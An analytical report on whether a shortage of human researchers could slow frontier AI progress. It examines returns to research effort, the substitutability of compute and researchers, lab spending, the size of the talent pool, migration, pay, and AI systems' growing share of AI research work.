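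Another source of error is leaving out outside researchers whose work contributes to the progress. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and also uses the published work of 900 people elsewhere. If it doubles its own staff while the number of outsiders stays the same, the workforce behind its progress grows by only 10 per cent. If its efficiency triples over the same period, *r* appears to be 1.6 when only the laboratory's staff are counted and 11.5 when the outsiders are included.

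Leaving out a group therefore makes the estimate of *r* too low if that group grows more slowly than the rest, and too high if it grows faster. The frontier laboratories have probably grown faster than the rest of the field, so estimates of *r* based only on their staff may be too low. This error should shrink as the laboratories publish less and learn less from one another, but they would then duplicate more of one another's discoveries.

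A new researcher may need a year or more to produce a useful result, and a laboratory may need several more months to include it in a large training run. These delays do not change the estimate of *r* if research effort has been growing at a constant rate, because its growth rate two years ago was then the same as today's.

Comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort in the same year gives a misleading *r* when the rate of hiring changes. Suppose efficiency triples every year while research effort grows 1.5-fold, which gives an *r* of 2.7. Effort then starts to triple every year, but the new work takes two years to affect the models. For those two years, the same-year comparison gives an *r* of 1, and an analyst may conclude that returns have collapsed. Estimates that use staff growth from the hiring boom after 2022 could have this error.

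The opposite error can occur when hiring slows. Efficiency would keep rising for a while because of the work of people already hired, so *r* would appear to increase just as the supply of new researchers was becoming a problem.

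## Spending, surveys and interviews: whether researchers or computing power is scarcer

Research staff and computing power have grown together for most of AI's recent history, so efficiency measurements can't show which has limited progress. Company accounts and researchers' opinions give some hints. Frontier laboratories seem to spend much more on research compute than on people, and some researchers who have worked there say that large experiments have to wait for chips. Whether more compute could make up for a shortage of researchers is a separate question, and the main attempt to measure it produced two contradictory results.

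### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each of whom can plan and analyse one experiment a month, but only enough chips to run 60 experiments a month. Hiring another 100 people or losing 20 would not change the number of experiments it runs. If the laboratory had enough chips for 150 experiments instead, a third of them would stand idle, and each researcher who left would reduce the total by one experiment a month. People and compute are perfect complements in this example, so the scarcer one alone determines how many experiments the laboratory can run.

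Researchers and computing power can partly replace each other. A researcher who thinks carefully about what to test may learn as much from ten runs as a careless colleague learns from thirty. A laboratory with spare chips can try hundreds of settings automatically instead of paying somebody to work out which ones look promising. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). People and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, complements if it is below 1, and perfect complements if it is 0.

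If both inputs start in balance and count equally, a standard equation for research effort is

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is the research workforce, each measured relative to its starting level. When compute stays fixed and the workforce grows, research effort rises by these factors:

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
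| 2 | 1.46x | 4.3x | 240x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x | 30x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The value of σ matters little for small changes but a great deal for large ones, because complements impose a ceiling on the speed-up. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with a ρ of −0.2, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling in the table is only twofold.

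Most of this debate is about a future in which AI provides almost unlimited research labour and compute is scarce. A shortage of human researchers is the opposite case. The equation treats the two inputs alike, so the table also applies when compute grows and the workforce does not. If compute grew tenfold, research effort would then rise 4.3-fold with a σ of 2 but only 1.8-fold with a σ of 0.5. Strong complementarity therefore makes a shortage of researchers more damaging, unless compute is even scarcer.

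### What laboratories spend on research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI spreads its research costs over. It assumed two, which turned a reported $1 billion of research compute into $2 billion. Without that adjustment, final runs would still account for only about 12 per cent of the total.

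Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for about 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

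These percentages compare one use of compute with another. A laboratory could spend 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments and still spend most of its research budget on people.

OpenAI's accounts suggest otherwise. Press reports put its salaries at about $700 million in 2024, or 12 per cent of its combined spending on salaries and research compute. AI companies also pay their staff in shares. If salaries made up 40 per cent of total pay, for example, counting all pay would raise the percentage to 26. Both percentages include every employee, so the figure for researchers alone was lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI that puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models.

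Anthropic's spending on research compute has grown much faster than its staff. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, about five times the roughly $1.2 billion spent a year earlier. Staff grew about 2.7-fold a year.

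This part of the compute bill rose from about $2 million to about $3.7 million per employee per year. Even if the average employee cost Anthropic $1 million a year, staff would account for only about a fifth of the combined spending on staff and this compute. But some of the compute is now used for work that employees would otherwise have done, so part of the shift in spending is from human to AI labour.

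OpenAI's compute commitments are also growing faster than its staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts those commitments at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, although this includes compute for serving customers. Its staff grew 1.5-fold in the year to March 2026.

### When a budget share measures importance

These shares would also measure how much each input contributes if an extra dollar achieved the same whether spent on compute or researchers. If it would achieve more when spent on researchers, managers should move money from compute to researchers until the advantage disappears. Suppose a laboratory that has done this spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers. One per cent more compute would cost $600,000 and one per cent more researchers would cost $400,000, so their effects on research would be in the ratio of 60 to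 40.

If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the elasticities equal the budget shares, 0.6 for computing power and 0.4 for researchers. Losing 10 per cent of the researchers would then reduce research effort by about 4 per cent.

Frontier laboratories may be far from this balance. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so its compute bill partly reflects old forecasts. Anthropic also says that customers want more compute than it has, which is a reason to buy chips unrelated to research. A company that more than doubles its staff every year may be limited by how many new employees it can train and manage, however much it is willing to pay them.

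One critic of spending-based estimates guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. An efficient company would then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips, but Anthropic seems to spend far more on chips. The guess may be wrong, but if it is right, Anthropic would like to hire many more good researchers and can't find or absorb them. Its low spending on researchers would then reflect a shortage of talent, and treating that spending as a measure of elasticity would wrongly suggest that researchers hardly matter.

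Even when a company spends efficiently, its budget shares indicate only the effects of small changes in staff or compute. If people and compute are complements, each remaining researcher matters more as researchers become scarcer, so researchers' current share of spending understates the damage from a severe shortage.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how laboratories responded to changing prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' time. If its relative price halves, a laboratory with a σ of 2 gives each researcher four times as much compute as before, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. With a σ of 0.5, each researcher gets only about 1.4 times as much as before, and people take a larger share.

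Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the market-research firm PitchBook and include people who do no research. Wages come partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

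In the baseline version, laboratories combine researchers with raw compute. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. As compute became cheaper, laboratories moved their budgets towards it.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still shifted money towards compute, which is consistent with their being unable to do without such experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

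The baseline estimate implies that a laboratory that can't find researchers can buy chips instead. The frontier-experiment estimate implies that extra chips help only if there are researchers to use them, and extra researchers only if there are experiments for them to run. If research compute and the size of training runs keep growing at the same rate, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Hiring would then help only until there were enough researchers to run them all.

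Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the baseline. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The frontier-experiment version has a worse problem, however. It is supposed to measure the role of the number of experiments, but it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so that number never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's near-perfect fit is no evidence that it is right.

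The baseline result isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. With a different calculation of compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which would make people and compute weak complements. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but that is generous when the second check moves the estimate from above 1 to below it.

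One of several objections to their work when they first circulated it was that the database they used for training compute misses most of laboratories' research compute. It implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the estimate depends on how compute per employee changes with prices. An error of the same proportion every year would cancel out, but one that grew or shrank as chips became cheaper would not.

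Another objection was that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the cost of a given experiment falls much faster than the price of a chip. Whitfill and Wu agreed. Correcting for this would move the baseline estimate closer to 1 but leave the frontier-experiment estimate unchanged, because the same improvement also makes the frontier training run cheaper.

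Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's findings inconclusive. That seems right, because Whitfill and Wu's study gives no good reason to prefer a σ of 2.58, 0 or anything in between. It does show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

More data of the same kind would probably not settle whether researchers or computing power is scarcer. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing evidence is weaker than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A laboratory could, for instance, give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people. Until there is better evidence,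 theorists have to do without it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour, and leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

### Whether the historical record rules out strong complements

Strong complementarity between compute and research labour looks doubtful because compute per researcher has already risen so much. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, while research labour at the frontier grew between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute per researcher.

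Laboratories kept buying chips for research, researchers kept asking for more, and progress did not stall. If σ had been 0.5, and people and compute had been in balance at the start, compute would have been so plentiful by the end that doubling it again would have raised research effort by only about 0.005 per cent. Laboratories should then have stopped buying chips for research long ago and spent the money on people.

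Compute was probably not so scarce in 2012 that even this growth only brought it into balance with the supply of researchers. If it had been, extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing in the early years, which is hard to believe because small teams with a few chips made important discoveries then.

A better reply is that if researchers need near-frontier experiments, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments laboratories can run. That number has not grown a hundred-million-fold, and it may not have grown at all, since training runs have expanded along with research budgets. Laboratories would have had to buy far more chips just to keep running the same number of informative experiments, so their spending is consistent with researchers and computing power being strong complements. Better software has also made researchers more productive, so effective labour has grown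 faster than headcount.

The strength of this reply depends on how often results from small experiments fail to hold at full size. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, which Epoch AI describes as a compute bottleneck. But if a researcher can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of its size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Improving these predictions is one way skilled people can make up for scarce compute. A laboratory can also stop enlarging its models for a while and look for ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Each success then reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

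The record is therefore good evidence that researchers and raw compute are not strong complements. Researchers and large experiments may still be strong complements, and that possibility matters more if compute growth slows, as some forecasters expect.

### What researchers say

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents tended to see talent, not compute, as the main limit on their work. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because laboratories' compute budgets have since multiplied. It also covered the field broadly, and most AI researchers never train a frontier model. Researchers tend to choose projects that suit the chips they have, so they may not feel short of compute even if more would let them do more valuable work.

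Forethought heard a different answer when it interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee at their company. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, increasing research labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have additional compute to run the copies.

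The interviewees first considered how much sooner they could have finished a project they had worked on. They then estimated how quickly the company could make the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. Their answers led to the estimate mentioned earlier, that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, limited mainly by the time needed to run experiments. One interviewee said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

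Whether researchers or compute was the main constraint depended on the kind of work. Small experiments need little compute, and most of the effort goes into writing the code, so extra labour would allow many more of them. One interviewee also thought that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose, was limited more by talent than by compute. Extra labour would help less with large experiments, because researchers usually test the code at a small scale first, which leaves few bugs to fix, and the run itself would still take as long.

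They disagreed about how much better people, or AI systems, could become at choosing experiments. One argued that many researchers are already good at it and that noisy results limit how good anyone can be. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that could pick more of them would gain a lot. This disagreement is about σ, because choosing better experiments is how labour replaces compute.

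If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, a 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 900 times as much labour corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93 in the equation behind the table. But a higher σ could also fit the interview answers if researchers duplicate each other's work. With a σ of 2, research effort would rise 240-fold, but progress would be only about 15 times faster if λ (the exponent for the duplication penalty in Jones's model) were 0.5. The interviews are therefore compatible with researchers and computing power being either complements or substitutes.

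A laboratory can depend heavily on its current researchers even if it would gain little from adding many more. With a σ of 0.5, 900 times as many researchers would only double research effort, but losing half of the current ones would reduce it by a third. The interviewees considered only an abundance of labour, so their answers are much weaker evidence about the effects of a shortage.

The five interviewees had direct experience of AI research, so their descriptions of how it works are much more reliable than their numerical estimates. Forethought found them through its professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. None had seen anything like a 900-fold increase in labour. The interviews also took place before reinforcement learning took up a large part of training compute, which may have changed where the bottlenecks are.

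Opinions about scarcity also depend on a person's job. Researchers at a laboratory compete with colleagues for chips, so each would get more done with a larger allocation, even if the company as a whole would gain more from hiring. A manager who has spent six months trying to fill a post may think researchers are scarcer.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If many managers answered, the survey would be an easy way to find out which input was scarcer at the time, but it would not measure σ well. For a laboratory with its inputs in balance, doubling the researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the two cases clearly, but few managers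 have had ten times the researchers with the same compute.

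## Education, migration and pay data: how many more people could do the work

The three largest frontier laboratories added about 6,000 employees in the year to March 2026, though not all of them were researchers. North American universities award only about 2,000 computer science doctorates a year, most of them outside AI, so the laboratories must have hired mainly people who trained earlier. Enough such people probably remain to hire for fast growth to continue for several years, but it is much less clear how good the later recruits will be.

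### How many people could do frontier research

Nobody has published a count of the people who do frontier research today. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd said that if AI agents could do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, effectively growing the research workforce about 1,000-fold. Those figures imply about 10,000 human researchers, but this is a guess made in conversation.

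Contributor lists show how large a single team can be. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of an Economist analysis, mentions 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including people in marketing, design and management. The Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. A dozen companies with 500 researchers each would have 6,000, so Todd's guess is at least the right order of magnitude.

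More people publish at the leading conferences. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes a study of 10,280 researchers by Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These were about 40 per cent of the people with papers at NeurIPS in 2025, which implies a total of about 25,700. The Economist's random sample of 600 papers had almost 4,000 authors, or about 6.6 per paper. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so the author lists had roughly 35,000 names, counting repeats. The two estimates agree if the average author appeared on 1.4 papers, which is plausible.

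The company Zeki Data makes a much broader count of people with visible work in AI, such as papers, datasets or models. Stanford HAI reports that Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025. Zeki's figures for 21 countries, not including China, add up to about 523,000. Many of these people apply AI to medicine or other fields and may never have tried to make a model more efficient. About 42 per cent of those in the United States, or roughly 93,000 people, have a doctorate.

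People from other fields would have to retrain. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, according to its Bureau of Labor Statistics, and its universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in physics and about as many in mathematics. These numbers are reliable, but no one knows what share of these people could learn to do frontier research. The developers alone would add 17,000 people to the pool if the share were one in a hundred, and 170,000 if it were one in ten.

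| Group | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers | about 10,000 | Guess implied by Todd's remark |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | about 25,700 | Calculated from a sample |
| AI authors and inventors in the United States with a doctorate | about 93,000 | Calculated from Zeki's count |
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | about 523,000 | Zeki's count |
| Software developers in the United States | about 1.7 million | Government statistics |

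The groups overlap, so they can't be added together. A workforce of 10,000 researchers could double a little over three times before exhausting a pool of 93,000, and between five and six times before exhausting a pool of 523,000.

The pool can also grow in the long run. India has about 50,000 of the people in Zeki's count. If it had as many per head as the United States, it would have more than 900,000. Reaching that number would take many years of investment in schools and universities, so it would do little for hiring in the early 2030s.

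### New doctorates

The Computing Research Association's yearly survey of university departments is the main record of computing degrees in North America. The latest edition, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, found that the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15 per cent in 2025.

The number of computer science doctorates is still rising because today's graduates started their degrees years ago. Departments reported 1,909 for 2024–25. Among departments that reported every year, the number rose by about 51 per cent in five years, or 8.5 per cent a year. Even this record growth was far slower than the 60 per cent annual growth in staff at the three largest laboratories.

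Only some of these graduates specialise in AI. Inside Higher Ed reports a share of 28 per cent from an older edition of the survey, which also covers computer engineering and information science. Applying that share to the latest figures for all three fields gives about 600 new AI doctorates a year. The share has probably risen since, but even double that number would be small compared with the laboratories' hiring.

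The Computing Research Association expects that the number of doctorates awarded is at or near its peak. New doctoral enrolments peaked in 2021 and were about 16 per cent lower by 2025. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that undergraduate enrolment at four-year colleges also fell in autumn 2025, by 8.1 per cent to about 606,000 students. This matters less for research because only a small fraction of undergraduates become researchers.

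Doctoral programmes in computing seem to have plenty of applicants. They received about 47,000 applications and made about 6,000 offers, or one for every eight applications. Many people apply to several programmes, so an individual's odds are better than one in eight. Still, universities could probably train more researchers if they had the money and supervisors.

### How a large stock allows fast growth

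Suppose that 100,000 people could do frontier research and 10,000 of them already do. Another 5,000 finish their training in the first year, and the number finishing grows by 8.5 per cent a year. Nobody retires, and laboratories want to double their research staff every year.

| Year | Frontier researchers | Growth | Others in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | | 90,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 100% | 85,000 |
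| 2 | 40,000 | 100% | 70,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 100% | 36,000 |
| 4 | 123,000 | 53% | 0 |
| 5 | 130,000 | 6% | 0 |

For three years, the small number of graduates does not limit hiring. Two years after the last full doubling, growth has fallen to 6 per cent because the laboratories can hire only new graduates. A few years of easy hiring are therefore poor evidence that the supply will last. Real hiring would slow more gradually.

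The laboratories can also reduce the future supply of researchers by hiring the professors who train them. The median computing department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each professor. A professor who joins a laboratory adds one researcher straight away, but if the university doesn't fill the post, it may produce about one fewer doctorate every two years. Universities can usually find replacements, because about a third of new doctorates with known jobs go into academia. That share has changed little, and the share of new doctorates from American universities hired by industry rose only from 60 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2025.

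### How long training takes

American doctoral programmes in computer science have about six times as many students as they admit each year, so the average student stays for roughly six years. Including a four-year bachelor's degree, the usual route takes about ten years. Someone who started university in autumn 2026 would finish around 2036, too late to help if growth in the workforce starts to slow in the early 2030s, as Todd expects.

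Many students do AI research before they graduate. According to figures from the data company Digital Science, cited by The Economist, students make up 47 per cent of active AI researchers in China and 30 per cent in the West. Much of the next decade's supply of researchers is therefore already doing research, though often with far less compute than a laboratory could provide.

People who already have a strong background in mathematics or programming can move into AI much faster. OpenAI has run a paid six-month residency for researchers and engineers from other fields, aiming to hire them afterwards. Residents are unusually able, and six months of training doesn't make them experienced researchers, so the programme shows how quickly a few people can retrain but not how many could.

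AI research doesn't require a doctorate. Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, doesn't have one. In Zeki's count, more than half of the AI authors and inventors in the United States have no recorded doctorate, and about a third have a master's degree as their highest qualification. Estimates based on doctorates alone will therefore understate the talent pool. But people without doctorates still need time to gain experience, so hiring them may simply move some of the training from universities to companies.

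### Where researchers study and work

Most data on the movement of AI researchers come from one method. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, looked up where NeurIPS authors had taken their first degree and where they worked, using the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for origin. The second edition of its study, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, used data from 2022. Carnegie China's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, is in effect its successor.

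*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for 2019. These results and InfoCom's later figures together show a rapid shift towards China.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
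| Those with a Chinese first degree who work or study in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The exact levels are uncertain. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which reports The Economist's analysis, puts the share working in China in 2025 at 37 per cent and the share who started out there at half. Both analyses show the same trend.

China's growth comes almost entirely from researchers who took their first degree there. If 57 per cent of the sample have a Chinese first degree and 69 per cent of those work in China, then 39 per cent of the sample both studied and work there. That is nearly all of the 41 per cent who work in China. Another 18 per cent have a Chinese first degree but work abroad, more than the 13 per cent who have an American first degree.

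The number of researchers in the United States can grow even while the American share falls. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of US authors rose by about a fifth between 2022 and 2025. Part of the apparent decline in share may also be due to American laboratories publishing less, as they now keep more of their work secret.

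China's many new researchers matter more to the talent pool as a whole. China also now produces a larger share of the world's published computing research. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China accounted for 40 per cent of the Association for Computing Machinery's articles in 2025, double their share in 2020. DeepSeek shows that researchers in China can reach the frontier without foreign training, since more than half of the DeepSeek authors the Hoover Institution studied had never had an affiliation outside China.

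### Migration and visas

Migration doesn't change the size of the world's talent pool, but it matters because American companies have better access to the most advanced chips. The supply of researchers available to those companies could tighten even while the worldwide pool grows.

So far, the United States has kept most of the researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

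The net inflow of researchers to the United States seems to have fallen from an average of 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025, according to Zeki's data, or from about 3,900 a year to about 300. Even the 2022 inflow was under 2 per cent of the number already there, so the fall alone makes little difference to the present size of the American pool. The data exclude talent in China and may miss students who arrive before they have published anything.

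Students are probably the more important route. At least half of the computer science doctorates in the North American survey went to people without permanent residence in the country. Of all new doctoral graduates from American universities, 93 per cent of those whose location is known took their first job in the United States. So a fall in the number of foreign students would reduce the supply of researchers several years later.

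American visa policy became stricter in 2025. In May the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for workers outside the country under the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gave higher-paid applicants a better chance in the yearly H-1B lottery.

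These changes are likely to hurt frontier laboratories less than other employers. A company that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford the charge, and its offers do well in a lottery weighted by pay. A university or small start-up may not be able to compete. Graduates who switch from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country are exempt from the charge. The main risk for the laboratories is therefore that fewer people will come to study.

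It is too early to say how large that effect will be. Total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26 per cent in 2025, and the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among several likely causes. International applications to doctoral programmes rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but most applicants for autumn 2025 applied the previous winter, before the new restrictions.

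China has also become more attractive to AI researchers. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, describes a push from the United States and a pull from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and says pay there is now close to Silicon Valley's. China's rules also let the government stop people who break export controls from going abroad for months or years if it considers their actions a threat to the country's industrial or technological security.

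### What very high pay means

In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The next month, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, about $250 million over four years. In 2026 TRT Haber reported that almost all of Anthropic's employees had become millionaires. Their wealth probably reflects the rising value of their shares more than what Anthropic had to offer to recruit them.

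Pay for ordinary new doctorates seems to be falling, which suggests that these sums are not a sign of a general shortage. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports that a survey of American employers projected lower starting salaries for computer science doctorates for the second year in a row. The projection for 2025 was already 9.2 per cent lower than the year before. The projected average for computer science was still higher than that for engineering, the only other doctoral field in the survey, at about $117,000.

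The survey covered only 150 organisations and included all of computer science, so pay for AI specialists could have risen while the average fell. Only 11 of the 1,515 new doctorates from American universities whose outcome is known were unemployed in 2025. The job market looks healthy, but employers don't seem to have run out of qualified people.

A second possibility is that companies are competing for a few people they consider exceptional. This can push pay very high even if thousands of other candidates are available, because an employer who wants one particular person gains little from hiring somebody else. Employers may also be paying partly for knowledge of a rival's unpublished methods, which is worth a lot to them but adds much less to the field's progress because the rival has already made the discovery.

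A third explanation for the enormous offers is the value of the compute that some researchers direct, which can make even a small advantage in skill worth a lot of money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $3.7 million a year on research compute for every employee. Someone who directs the research of 100 people may therefore control about $370 million of compute a year. If that person's judgement makes the compute 10 per cent more productive, the benefit is worth $37 million a year, or almost $150 million over four years.

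The second and third explanations fit together, and they explain the evidence better than a general shortage does. Large compute budgets make good judgement more valuable, so companies compete for the people who seem to have it. Record offers to a few researchers are therefore not a sign that the talent pool is nearly empty. A better warning would be a sustained rise in pay for ordinary AI researchers, especially if laboratories were also hiring less experienced people.

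If compute budgets explain much of researchers' pay, offers should fall when those budgets stop growing, even if good researchers are as rare as before. Pay is therefore an unreliable measure of scarcity, whether it is rising or falling.

### Whether later recruits contribute less

Research output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka studied publications in physics and chemistry and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². Under that rule, about 61 per cent of authors write only one paper, 15 per cent write two, and 6 per cent write ten or more. Paper counts exaggerate differences in ability, since senior people put their names on their students' papers and some authors have had longer careers, but few researchers would claim that everyone contributes equally.

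If laboratories hire the best people first, each new group of recruits will contribute less than the last. Suppose productivity halves with each tenfold drop in rank, so that the 10,000th-best researcher is half as productive as the 1,000th-best. A workforce ten times as large then produces only five times as much, and doubling the staff raises output by about 62 per cent. This loss adds to the duplication penalty, because it would occur even if no two researchers did the same work.

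On that assumption, growth from 10,000 researchers to 93,000 would raise the effective amount of research labour less than fivefold. That is a little over two doublings, compared with a little over three if all the researchers were equally good. The rate of decline is invented for the example, and no one knows the true rate. If the decline were steeper, most of the people in the larger estimates of the pool would add little research labour.

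The little direct evidence doesn't show researcher quality declining as a laboratory grows. The Hoover Institution studied 223 DeepSeek authors in April 2025 and repeated the analysis after two more papers had raised the number to 356. The larger group was more cited and had better credentials than the smaller one had a year earlier. The comparison is limited because citations accumulate with time and DeepSeek became famous between the two analyses. Still, it suggests that a laboratory can grow by more than half without obviously lowering its standards.

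Laboratories also can't rank candidates perfectly, so they miss some excellent researchers. Other able people have not yet entered the field, or work in countries and companies where they have little compute. High pay can attract people who would otherwise go into finance or physics. If enough of these people join, the quality of new recruits could hold steady for some time even while the workforce grows quickly.

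## Studies of AI doing AI research: whether software can fill the gap

AI systems could add research labour without drawing on the human talent pool. They now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but they failed to answer open-ended research questions in a detailed independent test. Rough estimates suggest that AI assistance could make up for slower hiring for a few years, although it is probably still too weak to speed up progress without growth in other inputs. Much of the evidence is self-reported by AI companies and their staff.

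### Copies, quality and the work left to people

The amount of AI labour depends on how many copies of a model a laboratory runs and how good each copy is. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the effective number of AI researchers:

N = K · C^γ

*K* is the computing power spent on running AI models as researchers. *C* is the models' capability, measured as *e* raised to their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. On this scale, estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so each copy of a model that scores ten points higher would be worth about 4 to 20 copies of the old one.

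The formula probably overstates what large numbers of weak copies can do. If a model can't find a certain kind of error, running it a thousand times may not help. But copies have one advantage over human recruits, which is that the thousandth is as able as the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent duplication penalty to a fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew. If that is right, adding AI researchers would bring a smaller penalty than adding people.

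If AI speeds up only some research tasks, the tasks people still do limit the overall pace. Suppose that coding takes half the time on a project, and choosing and interpreting experiments takes the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a team can complete about 1.8 times as many projects in the same period. Even instant coding would only double the number.

The figure of 1.8 also depends on people being able to switch between coding and designing experiments. In a team of 50 coders and 50 experiment designers, faster coding produces no extra projects until some of the coders learn to design experiments. AI could therefore end a shortage of programmers without easing the shortage of people with good research judgement.

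Human code review similarly became the constraint at Anthropic as its Claude models wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

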